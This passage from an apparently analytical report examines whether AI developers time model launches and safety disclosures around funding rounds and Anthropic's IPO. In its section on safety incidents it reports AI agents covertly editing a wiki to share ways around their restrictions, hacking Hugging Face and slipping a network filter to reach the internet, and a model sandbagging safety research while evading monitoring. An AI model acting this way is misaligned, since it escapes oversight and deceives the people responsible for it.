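| xAI, about $5 billion, plus debt | 1 July 2025 | Grok 3, 134 days | Grok 4, 8 days | Yes |
| Anthropic, $13 billion | 2 September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, 28 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 27 days | No |
| OpenAI, tender offer | 2 October 2025 | GPT-5, 56 days | GPT-5.1, 41 days | No |
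| xAI, $20 billion | 6 January 2026 | Grok 4.1, 50 days | Grok 4.20, about 6 weeks | No |
| Zhipu, Hong Kong listing | 8 January 2026 | GLM-4.7, 17 days | GLM-5, 34 days | No |
| MiniMax, Hong Kong listing | 9 January 2026 | M2.1, 17 days | M2.5, 34 days | No |
| Anthropic, $30 billion | 12 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 7 days | Claude Opus 4.7, 63 days | Yes |
| OpenAI, $110 billion | 27 February 2026 | GPT-5.2, 78 days | GPT-5.4, 6 days | Yes |
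| Anthropic, $65 billion | 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, same day | Claude Fable 5, about 12 days | Yes |

The count stops at the end of May 2026 because Anthropic and OpenAI both submitted draft IPO filings in June, and almost any launch after that could look like part of the preparations.

Five of the 11 sales were hits. To judge that number, it helps to know how many hits chance would produce. If launches arrive at random every m days on average, the chance that at least one falls within w days either side of a sale is:

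1 − exp(−2w/m)

Between January 2025 and May 2026, OpenAI made seven major launches and Anthropic eight, an average of one every 69 days per company. With w = 14, the chance of a hit is 33 percent. Eleven sales would then produce three or four hits by chance, and five or more 29 percent of the time. The 69-day average is only a rough guide for xAI, Zhipu and MiniMax. For OpenAI and Anthropic alone, four of seven sales were hits, and at least four would occur by chance 17 percent of the time.

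Real launches are also more evenly spaced than random ones, which makes hits more likely. If a company launched a model exactly every 69 days, a sale on a random date would be a hit 41 percent of the time, so 11 sales would produce four or five hits. The table shows no clear sign of clustering.

Small changes to the rules would change that answer. With a window of 17 days instead of 14, OpenAI's March 2025 round and both Hong Kong listings become hits, making the total eight out of 11. Chance would produce that many only about 2 percent of the time. Someone who chose the window after looking at the dates could therefore report a striking result.

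What counts as a launch matters just as much. OpenAI released a popular image generator six days before its March 2025 round and the video generator Sora 2 two days before its tender offer. Counting such products as launches adds hits, but it also makes accidental hits more common. If the average gap between launches fell to 45 days, each sale would have a 46 percent chance of a hit, and six or more hits in eight sales would occur by luck about one time in ten.

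A sample this small can easily miss a real effect. If the chance rate is 33 percent, at least seven of the 11 sales must be hits for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Even if fundraising raised the true rate to 50 percent, that would happen only 27 percent of the time. The count makes a very strong effect less likely, but it gives little evidence for or against a moderate one.

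### Were the launches early enough to raise the price?

Four of the five hits probably came too late to affect the price, unless investors had seen the models privately. Grok 4 and GPT-5.4 came out after their companies had announced the sales. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about a month after Anthropic had reportedly signed its term sheet. In Anthropic's March 2025 round, investors were discussing a valuation of about $60 billion in January, before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in late February.

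Announcement dates can also mislead. *OpenAI's latest funding round was so popular early investors were reportedly miffed* (Smith, 2025) described an $8.3 billion investment in OpenAI on 1 August, six days before GPT-5 came out. The money was part of the $40 billion round that OpenAI had announced in March at a valuation of $300 billion, so the timing is less suspicious than it looks. Talks about the $500 billion tender offer leaked in the same week as GPT-5's release. The launch may well have helped that price, but the table records a gap of 56 days between the two.

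The Hong Kong listings fit the suspicion that companies time launches around fundraising better than any of the five hits. Zhipu released GLM-4.7 eight days before it opened its share offer at a fixed price, and MiniMax released M2.1 eight days before it opened its offer. Buyers in both offers could take the new model into account.

There is little sign that Zhipu or MiniMax rushed, though. GLM-4.7 came 83 days after Zhipu's previous flagship, which had come only 64 days after the one before it. MiniMax's M2.1 came just 57 days after M2, but the company kept up that pace after listing, releasing the next version 51 days later.

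### 28 May 2026

The closest coincidence in the table came on a Thursday in late May, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.8 and the funding news followed shortly afterwards, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic Hits $965 Billion Valuation*. The company had raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Its value before the new cash, $900 billion, was more than double its post-money valuation of $380 billion in February, 15 weeks earlier.

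Anthropic had so far let only a small number of organizations use Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model, because of the model's hacking ability. In its launch announcement, *Claude Opus 4.8*, the company also said it expected to bring "Mythos-class models to all our customers in the coming weeks", once it had finished stronger safeguards. Four days later, Anthropic submitted its draft IPO registration statement. It released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, in the second week of June.

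All this helped Anthropic's publicity, but the launch of Opus 4.8 almost certainly did not produce the $965 billion valuation. The company named about 30 investors in the round, who must have agreed on a price before the announcement. Cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of the $65 billion raised.

Opus 4.8 was also a small upgrade, which Anthropic called "a modest but tangible improvement". *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation* (Nolan, 2026) reports a mixed reception. The testing company Andon Labs found that the model did worse than Opus 4.7 on some business tasks.

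Revenue better explains the price. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew faster than its valuation, from about $10 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May. The prospect of selling a Mythos-class model to everyone probably mattered to investors too, but they didn't need to wait for the public promise. Fortune had reported the model's existence in March, and Anthropic could brief investors in confidence.

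Opus 4.8 may have come early. It launched 42 days after Opus 4.7, while the gaps between Anthropic's earlier major launches in the period the table covers ranged from 55 to 87 days. The shorter gap is consistent with Anthropic hurrying a modest upgrade to have a new product to show on the day of its funding announcement.

However, Anthropic's releases were already speeding up, and Fable 5 came less than two weeks after Opus 4.8. According to The Next Web, Fable 5's safeguards pass sensitive requests, such as those about cybersecurity, to Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore had a technical reason to release Opus 4.8, or a similar weaker model, before Fable 5, though not necessarily on that Thursday.

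### Other reasons for launches and sales to coincide

The simplest explanation for 28 May is that Anthropic combined its announcements for publicity after the funding round's price was settled. Nolan covered the funding, the new model and the Mythos promise in a single article. Combining them couldn't change what the new investors paid, but it could impress customers, job applicants and potential buyers in the coming IPO. If companies often do this, launches will cluster around the dates when funding rounds are announced rather than when they are priced.

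A good launch can also lead to a funding round, as investors see a strong model and customers start paying for it. Rounds take time to close, so the sale should then come weeks or months after the launch, and a 14-day window would miss most of the effect. Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview in early April, about seven weeks before the May funding announcement. That is a plausible time for negotiating a round, and it fits the finding from venture capital that sellers go to market after a success.

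New computing capacity could lead to both a launch and a funding round, because a developer needs chips to train a model and serve its users, and cash to pay for them. In the weeks before its May round, Anthropic signed deals with Amazon and with Google and Broadcom for up to ten gigawatts of capacity in total. It also arranged to use SpaceX's existing data centers for a reported $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, which is nearly a quarter of the money raised in the round.

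Nolan reports that Anthropic had been struggling to meet demand at busy times. With Opus 4.8, the company raised usage limits in its coding tool and cut the price of the model's fast mode by two-thirds. Both changes would be easier with more chips. This explanation is hard to test because companies announce capacity deals but seldom say when the chips come into use.

Competition can move launch dates without any share sale. OpenAI's shortest gap between major launches in the period was the 29 days between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, in late 2025. During those 29 days, Google released Gemini 3, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI's next share sale came 78 days after GPT-5.2, so the launch doesn't count as a hit. But talks about that sale leaked about a week after the launch, so executives may already have been thinking about fundraising.

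Competition and fundraising are hard to separate because investors compare developers with each other. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from September, is the most direct evidence of motive. Three unnamed people said Anthropic was considering a launch before its IPO to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. On the corporate spending platform Ramp, Astra accounted for about 13 percent of business spending on AI, compared with about 8 percent for Claude Fable. Some investors told Reuters they were reconsidering whether Anthropic still led the market for business customers.

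In this account, the rival's launch prompted Anthropic to act. Anthropic would have wanted its customers back even without the coming IPO, but the IPO gave it more reason to worry about what investors thought that autumn.

The same report also describes reasons to delay the launch. Anthropic was still evaluating the model's safety, and executives were weighing the cost of new models against profits because rising interest rates had made investors more concerned about when the company would make money. A share sale could therefore delay an expensive launch. The report describes deliberations, not a decision to change the launch date, and Anthropic declined to comment.

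OpenAI is a possible counterexample from the same season. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reported that the company was raising extra money at a $1.4 trillion valuation in the week ending 2 October. *Anthropic's IPO Can't Wait Forever* (Dotan, Hillier and Renbarger, 2026) reported that OpenAI scrapped a planned rollout of Astra that same week because of safety concerns. A company that let fundraising set its launch dates would probably have gone ahead. Three weeks later, *OpenAI Cuts $150 Billion Valuation as Anthropic Reports $80 Billion Loss* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reported that OpenAI had lowered the proposed valuation to $1.25 trillion. There is no good evidence that the canceled rollout caused the cut.

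### What investors' later payments depend on

An investor who makes funding conditional on a model's release gives the developer a reason to hurry. Some of the conditions in OpenAI's largest deals are public, and most of those do not concern model releases.

The Japanese investor SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, including money from co-investors. It completed the first $10 billion on 15 April. Under the terms in SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, the other $30 billion depended on a deadline of the end of 2025, or in some circumstances early 2026, for OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary to change how it divided profits among its owners. If it missed the deadline, the second payment would fall to $10 billion, according to SoftBank Group's *Annual Report FY2025* (2025).

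Under those terms, up to $20 billion depended on OpenAI finishing its restructuring on time, not on finishing a model. SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) dates SoftBank's own share of the second payment to 26 December. GPT-5.2 had come out 15 days earlier, so without the published terms, the release and the payment could easily have seemed connected.

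In February 2026, SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI, with payments scheduled by date. SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) dates the second $10 billion to 1 July and the planned third to 1 October. The investment was subject only to "customary closing conditions" (SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026)). Such conditions often let an investor refuse to pay if the business has suffered serious harm, so a disaster might have put a payment at risk, but an early launch would not have brought the money forward. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) reported that the chipmaker Nvidia also planned to pay its $30 billion in three installments.

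Amazon's conditional $35 billion may be the exception, because its undisclosed milestone was reportedly technological. While the terms were still being negotiated, Reuters, citing the technology news site The Information, reported that one possible condition was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined level at which AI matches people across most kinds of thinking. According to GeekWire's *Filings*, Amazon would have had five business days to buy all the remaining shares once OpenAI met the milestone. If a new model could satisfy the definition, OpenAI had a strong financial incentive to finish it and declare the milestone met.

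Altman played down the AGI theory, telling CNBC, "We’re not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". His remark was about deals that end at AGI, so it doesn't rule out a payment that AGI triggers. The original announcement is perhaps a better clue. In February, Amazon expected to invest the $35 billion "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". That sounds like something that would happen sooner than AGI, although the phrase could also refer to an IPO.

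Amazon then paid early. It invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion in July, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026), which notes that Amazon didn't specify in its filing which milestones had released the money. 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic* cites a Financial Times report that none had. In this account, OpenAI had neither gone public nor made the required breakthrough, but Amazon agreed to pay after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April, which let Amazon sell OpenAI cloud services without a legal fight.

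The second account is more convincing. Amazon had the right to buy the shares whenever it liked, and it had a commercial reason to do so because OpenAI had promised to spend an additional $100 billion on its cloud services over eight years. GPT-5.5 also came out in April, but there is no evidence that it affected the payment.

Amazon's $35 billion commitment may still have been tied to a product launch. GeekWire found that the commitment would lapse if a separate collaboration agreement between Amazon and OpenAI ended. The companies were building a system for running AI agents on Amazon's cloud, and OpenAI expected to launch it within a few months. The agreement isn't public, so it's unclear whether missing that launch could have ended it. If so, OpenAI would have had a financial reason to launch on time.

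SoftBank and Amazon haven't publicly made any payment in these deals depend on a safety result, such as a model passing a test, or said that they would withhold money after an incident. The hidden parts of Amazon's contract include the events that could end its obligation to invest, which might include a safety failure.

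## Have AI companies held back safety problems while raising private money?

Leaks, outside researchers or the companies themselves have provided enough dates to compare each of the eight cases below with a share sale, though most cases are still missing some information. All eight involve OpenAI or xAI, but other developers may have hidden their problems better.

| Company and its bad news | Company knew | Share price settled | Investors told | Public told |
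|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: hacker copied internal messages | By April 2023 | About April 2023, and again by late 2023 | Unknown | 4 July 2024 |
| OpenAI: board lost trust in its chief executive | By mid-November 2023 | About October 2023 | 17 November 2023 | 17 November 2023 |
| OpenAI: hurried tests of GPT-4o | May 2024 | By 2 October 2024 | By 12 July 2024 | 12 July 2024 |
| xAI: risk results for Grok 4 | By mid-July 2025 | By 1 July 2025 | Unknown | 20 August 2025 |
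| xAI: Grok made sexualized images of real people | Unknown | Unknown, but by 6 January 2026 | By early January 2026 | By early January 2026 |
| OpenAI: agents took over a wiki | About 21 June 2026 | Not settled by 1 December 2026 | Unknown | 4 September 2026 |
| OpenAI: agent in training reached the internet | 20 September 2026 | Not settled by 1 December 2026 | By about 25 September 2026 | About 25 September 2026 |
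| OpenAI: model did worse on safety work | Unknown | Not settled by 1 December 2026 | By 4 November 2026 | 4 November 2026 |

### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from a staff discussion forum. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023, according to the New York Times, which broke the story about 15 months later, on 4 July 2024. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed the culprit was a private individual with no links to a foreign government.

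Investors were buying OpenAI's shares in April 2023, the same month that executives told the staff about the intrusion. TechCrunch reported on 28 April that venture capital firms had bought about $300 million of shares at a valuation of $27 billion to $29 billion. Whether anyone told these investors about the intrusion is unknown. If nobody did, the sale fits the suspicion that companies delay disclosing safety problems while raising money quite well, but it can't explain why OpenAI stayed silent for another 14 months. The hacker also never reached the systems on which OpenAI builds its models, so a reasonable investor might not have cared much.

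By October 2023, OpenAI was arranging a tender offer, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, in which employees would sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. On 17 November, before the sale was complete, the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. It said only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors.

The timing was very bad for anyone hoping to sell shares. Three of the four directors who voted for the removal were outsiders, and OpenAI's independent directors held no equity, so they had nothing to gain by waiting. Employees had a lot at stake, and more than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman was back within five days. The tender offer gave staff a financial reason to want the crisis over quickly, though loyalty and fear for the company's future no doubt mattered too. The sale went ahead, and the New York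 Times reported in February 2024 that it had closed at a valuation of at least $80 billion.

Accounts differ on how much safety had to do with Altman's removal. According to Fortune (2025), early explanations centered on his communication with the board, particularly about AI safety, and senior executives were later reported to have questioned his fitness for the job. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for OpenAI's new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found a breakdown in trust and concluded that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or what OpenAI had told investors. OpenAI didn't publish the full report.

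Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, gave a different account in May 2024, saying that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In October 2025, another of the four, OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He confirmed that he wrote a memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and said that much of its material came from Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer at the time. This was sworn testimony, not a court's finding, and the lawsuit was about OpenAI's turn towards profit rather than the tender offer.

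The crisis is poor evidence that OpenAI delayed bad news for a share sale, because the board announced it during one. But if Toner is right, the directors didn't have an accurate picture of the company's safety work, so they couldn't have given investors one.

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. On 12 July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the paper. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

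OpenAI announced its next funding round, of $6.6 billion, on 2 October 2024. Investors had nearly three months before then to read about the hurried tests. The round was too far off to be a likely reason for the hurry in May, and Google's conference is a more likely one. In a 2025 lawsuit, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT also alleged that OpenAI compressed the testing because of competition with Google.

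OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card on 8 August, 87 days after launching the model but before selling the shares. Much of the card dealt with voice mode, which OpenAI had begun giving to a small group of users only nine days earlier, so the lag was much shorter for voice than for text.

Tender offers may also have discouraged employees from disclosing safety problems, even if no executive postponed an announcement. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company could also exclude former employees from tender offers, which may be the only practical way to sell shares in a private company. Warning the public could therefore have cost a former employee a lot of money. Altman apologized, and OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. In June, CNBC reported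 that OpenAI would let current and former staff sell shares on the same terms.

A group of whistleblowers then complained to the SEC in a letter that the Washington Post published in July 2024. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators, and to give up whistleblower rewards. SEC rules forbid companies, including private ones, from obstructing people who want to report a possible violation. According to Longterm Wiki, a US senator cited the complaint in an August 2024 letter demanding information from Altman. OpenAI said that its policies protected employees' right to report possible violations. The SEC rarely comments on a complaint unless it brings a case.

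Former employees often reveal when a company learned of a problem. If the allegations are correct, the agreements would have made long disclosure lags harder to find by keeping them quiet.

### xAI's missing card and its January round

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Safety researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI criticized it publicly within about a week. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, so it had results that it wasn't publishing. The card appeared on 20 August, 42 days after the launch.

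The funding dates don't fit the idea that xAI withheld the results to protect a sale. xAI had already priced its July share sale when it launched Grok 4, and it published the card 20 weeks before it announced its next round. Investors in the July sale may have seen test results privately, but nobody has said so.

xAI's next sale coincided with a scandal. In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, so that they appeared in underwear or less. Some of the pictures were of children. By the first days of January, governments in several countries were demanding action. On 6 January, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, more than the $15 billion it had sought, and listed its image and video generator among its achievements. It limited image generation on X to paying subscribers three days later, and announced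 tighter restrictions the following week.

xAI could not have hidden this problem, because Grok was posting the images in public. When the company first knew is unknown, and so is the pricing date, though reports of a round of $15 billion at a valuation of about $230 billion had been circulating since November. The investors had probably agreed on a price before the outcry. They still went ahead in the middle of it, which suggests that they didn't expect it to do serious damage to the company's value.

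The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated later in January that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days. xAI was better placed than any outsider to count them before 6 January, but it is not known whether it did.

This case weakens the argument for delay in one respect. If investors expect a scandal to pass, the company can raise the money without fixing the problem, which may be no better for the people in the photographs.

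### The German wiki

OpenAI's longest well-documented silence about a safety problem in 2026 began in June. The company was testing AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, by having them look things up on the web under a time limit. The agents discovered that they could edit DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German site for programmers, and used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

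SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) dates the first successful edit to 24 May. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, a human moderator noticed the spam on 2 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. When the moderator deleted pages, the agents made backup copies. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network began browsing the site. The edits stopped the next day, apart from a final burst at the start of July.

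The public learned of this on 4 September, when Reuters and a group of independent researchers, the Nightingale Collective, published their findings. If OpenAI knew by 21 June, the public found out 75 days later. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, notes that OpenAI's statement didn't say when it learned of the incident, so the June date is an inference from the visits and the sudden stop. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, reports that two researchers had found the edits by searching the open web.

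There are several explanations for the silence:

- OpenAI said it had treated misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what people intended, as a research question to write up in system cards rather than as a security incident.
- Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had put pressure on anyone, which isn't quite the same accusation.
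- Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, a Reuters report, says that officials kept the matter under wraps while executives dealt with a worse incident, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

The last of these can explain only part of the delay. According to Willison, OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack on 19 July, four weeks after the visits to the wiki.

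Fundraising is also a possible motive, because OpenAI was preparing for an IPO that summer and was still receiving money investors had promised earlier, including July payments from SoftBank and Amazon. It is not known whether either investor knew about the wiki. But the price of the shares they were buying was already fixed, and a defaced hobby site was unlikely to give SoftBank grounds for refusing to pay. The launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, one day before the story came out, gave OpenAI a more immediate reason to keep quiet. No document or testimony has connected the silence to the launch or the money.

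OpenAI handled the Hugging Face attack differently. By its own account, it told the public the day after it discovered the breach, but the length of the delay depends heavily on when OpenAI should have known. In a letter to Altman, Greg Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, pointed out that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and that the company had let the tests continue. The delay was about three weeks if measured from the first alarm.

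The early announcement was also incomplete. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes OpenAI's 37-page account, published on 26 August alongside a 91-page analysis by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Casar wrote that these reports revealed a much larger attack than OpenAI had first described, involving some 700 agents. OpenAI had asked the outside groups to look only at a period that ended on 13 July, and Casar complained in his letter that this left out the agents' use of message boards from May onwards. On 31 August, OpenAI mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote to its reply to Congress but did not describe them. Reuters described some of them four days later.

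The European Commission may have known sooner. It confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when. EU law gives developers of the riskiest models 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days in the worst cases. The report goes to the regulator, so a company could obey the rule and still delay telling investors and the public.

### Bad news in the middle of a funding round

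Within two weeks of the wiki story, OpenAI was seeking new funding. Hilotin's *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks* described discussions with major investors by 16 September. At the end of the month, The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026) reported that the company wanted at least $30 billion at a pre-money valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The talks were at an early stage, and OpenAI had just postponed its IPO. Dina's *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (2026) called the sale a bridge, a round that funds a company until a later, larger one.

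OpenAI published a series of embarrassing findings that autumn, which suggests it was not following a simple policy of staying silent until the money arrived.

On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process for disclosing misaligned behavior, along with six reports on incidents the company had seen in the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, covered the reports the same day. Some of these problems may have been months old. OpenAI released the reports together, less than two weeks after outsiders had exposed the wiki, which looks like the pattern in Acharya and colleagues' model, where bad news from outside prompts companies to disclose what they have been holding back.

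Four days later, an agent in a training run got onto the live internet. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI had meant the agent to search a stored copy of the web, but the agent found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a system can look up, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI admitted in its incident report that its safety case had assumed this couldn't happen.

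The pause in training that followed became public on about 25 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI decided on the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. OpenAI later dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October. Both accounts can be right, because IANS quotes OpenAI as saying it stopped the affected run first and "subsequently" decided to pause its other work on its most capable models.

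So the lag was about five days, and OpenAI announced the pause while it was still in force. It had been slower to disclose the previous one. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had already suspended some training after the Hugging Face attack. SoftBank's next $10 billion was due on 1 October, less than a week after the September announcement, so OpenAI could easily have waited if it had been anxious about the payment.

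The disclosure of 4 November is harder to explain as a delaying tactic. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some tasks when it took them to be safety research, without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16 percent when framed as making AI more capable. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed this. The company published the study while the funding round was still open, after it had reportedly cut the valuation it was seeking.

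It is not known when OpenAI's staff first noticed the behavior. Customers had been using Astra since its launch 62 days before the study came out. If staff saw the problem in August, the company launched the model without telling anyone, even though it later told investors before they agreed on a price. The November study is good evidence against the claim that OpenAI holds bad news until its shares are sold, but it doesn't rule out that the company delayed disclosure for the sake of the launch.

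By December, OpenAI was seeking a smaller round. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that it wanted no more than $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, because investors had shown less interest than it expected, and that it hadn't completed even this sale. The safety news may have put some investors off, but they had other reasons to hesitate. Reports in September had put OpenAI's annualized revenue close to $70 billion, and Axios reported in October that the real figure was $20 billion lower.

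But suppose the disclosures caused the whole fall in the valuation, and OpenAI is really worth $1.4 trillion. Investors who put in $20 billion at $1.25 trillion would own 20/1,270 of a company worth $1,420 billion including their investment, a stake worth about $22.4 billion. The disclosures would have cost existing shareholders about $2.4 billion, or less than 0.2 percent of the company. OpenAI might well accept that loss to avoid another story like the wiki, especially since investors could sue if they later discovered that it had hidden something.

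OpenAI may also have had less to gain from staying silent by then. In Dye's model, a company can hide bad news only because investors think it may have none. After the wiki, the Hugging Face attack and two pauses, few investors could have believed that OpenAI might have none. We therefore can't tell from the autumn disclosures how OpenAI would behave if reporters and members of Congress weren't asking questions. The longest lag in the table is for the 2023 intrusion, which happened when hardly anyone was scrutinizing the company.

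### Google had no shares to sell

Google had no funding round to protect in 2025, but it was still late with a safety document. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March and published the model card 22 days later, on 16 April. The card was six pages long, and critics complained that it left out much of what outsiders needed to judge the model's risks. In August, 60 British MPs signed a letter accusing Google of breaking a promise to governments about safety reporting.

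Google's parent company, Alphabet, was paying for AI mainly out of its own profits. Its operations generated about $125 billion in cash in 2024, and it planned to invest about $75 billion in 2025, mostly in data centers and equipment. Alphabet was also buying back its own shares, so a lower price would have let it buy more for the same money. Its executives own stock and would still rather see the price rise, but they had no funding round with a pricing date to plan around.

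Competition is the most likely reason Google's model card was late. Google was releasing models much faster than it had a year earlier, and writing up the tests took longer than releasing the product. Competition, rather than pressure from investors, probably also explains much of the lag at OpenAI and xAI. Google's card came 22 days after release, compared with 42 days for xAI's Grok 4 and 87 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but three models are far too few to show that fundraising caused the difference.

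*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. One question was whether the developer tests a model's risks before release and publishes the results on release. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to disclose risk evaluations, but often with too little detail for outsiders to judge or repeat them, and only some let third parties test a model before release. The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

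Some companies also make it hard for outsiders to report problems. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies selling AI products and found that 36 percent had no established policy for receiving reports of security flaws. These companies may stay silent about a flaw because they haven't heard about it, rather than because they are raising money.

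If raising money made companies more secretive, scores on the transparency index should have fallen further for companies that depend on selling shares than for those with other income. Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores dropped between 2024 and 2025. Amazon lost 2 points, Google 6 and Meta 29, and all three could pay for AI largely from other businesses. Anthropic lost 5, OpenAI 14 and the French developer Mistral 37, and these three relied on investors. The average fall was 12 points in the first group and 19 in the second, but Meta and Mistral account for most of the difference from the 4 and 9.5 points that the other companies lost on average. Many of the index's questions were also replaced in 2025, so some of each fall may reflect the new questions rather than greater secrecy.

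## What did Anthropic's stock market listing reveal about safety, and when?

An IPO leaves many more dated records of what a company told investors about safety than a private funding round does, because the company has to publish each version of its registration statement. Researchers can therefore compare safety news with pricing more closely for Anthropic's November 2026 listing than for the private rounds of OpenAI or xAI.

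In its notice of 1 June, Anthropic (2026) said that the confidential draft it had submitted to the SEC gave it the option of going public once the review was finished, but it didn't mention safety. Most of the information about safety came later, over a few weeks in autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic submits its draft S-1 in confidence |
| August | Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models |
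| 26 October | The S-1 becomes public, with no price |
| 2 November | First amendment: Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated research |
| 5 November | METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes its assessment of that acceleration |
| 9 November | Anthropic dates the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| 10 November | Second amendment: Anthropic has met the threshold; the road show opens |
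| 18 November | Anthropic prices the shares at $83 |
| 19 November | Trading begins |
| 20 November | An Anthropic mathematician releases a proof of the Riemann hypothesis |

The safety news did not shrink the sale. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares from the company and its selling shareholders at $70 to $78 each, worth about $61 billion at the midpoint. Eight days later, they sold 980 million shares for about $81 billion, a third more than the midpoint value.

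### New disclosures and old ones

Anthropic's risk factors run to about 69,800 words. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) counted nine items on safety, six of them about AI itself. The six cover dangers such as weapons development, cyberattacks, models acting on their own and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Huxiu called this the first detailed disclosure of the technology's safety risks.

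That is true of securities filings at most. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, spends more than 60 pages on misalignment alone. It discusses models hiding their capabilities, models realizing that they are being tested, and gaps in the company's monitoring of its staff's use of Claude. An earlier Anthropic article, *When AI builds itself*, revealed that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. It also said that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control of AI.

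Much of the S-1's most striking language repeats these points from the August report. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models write a large share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into later models. It also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

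Other passages belong more naturally in a securities filing. Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also described incidents in which its models had entered real systems. Companies rarely disclose actual incidents in their filings. In the Allmendinger study, they disclosed fewer than 2 percent of the incidents linked to them.

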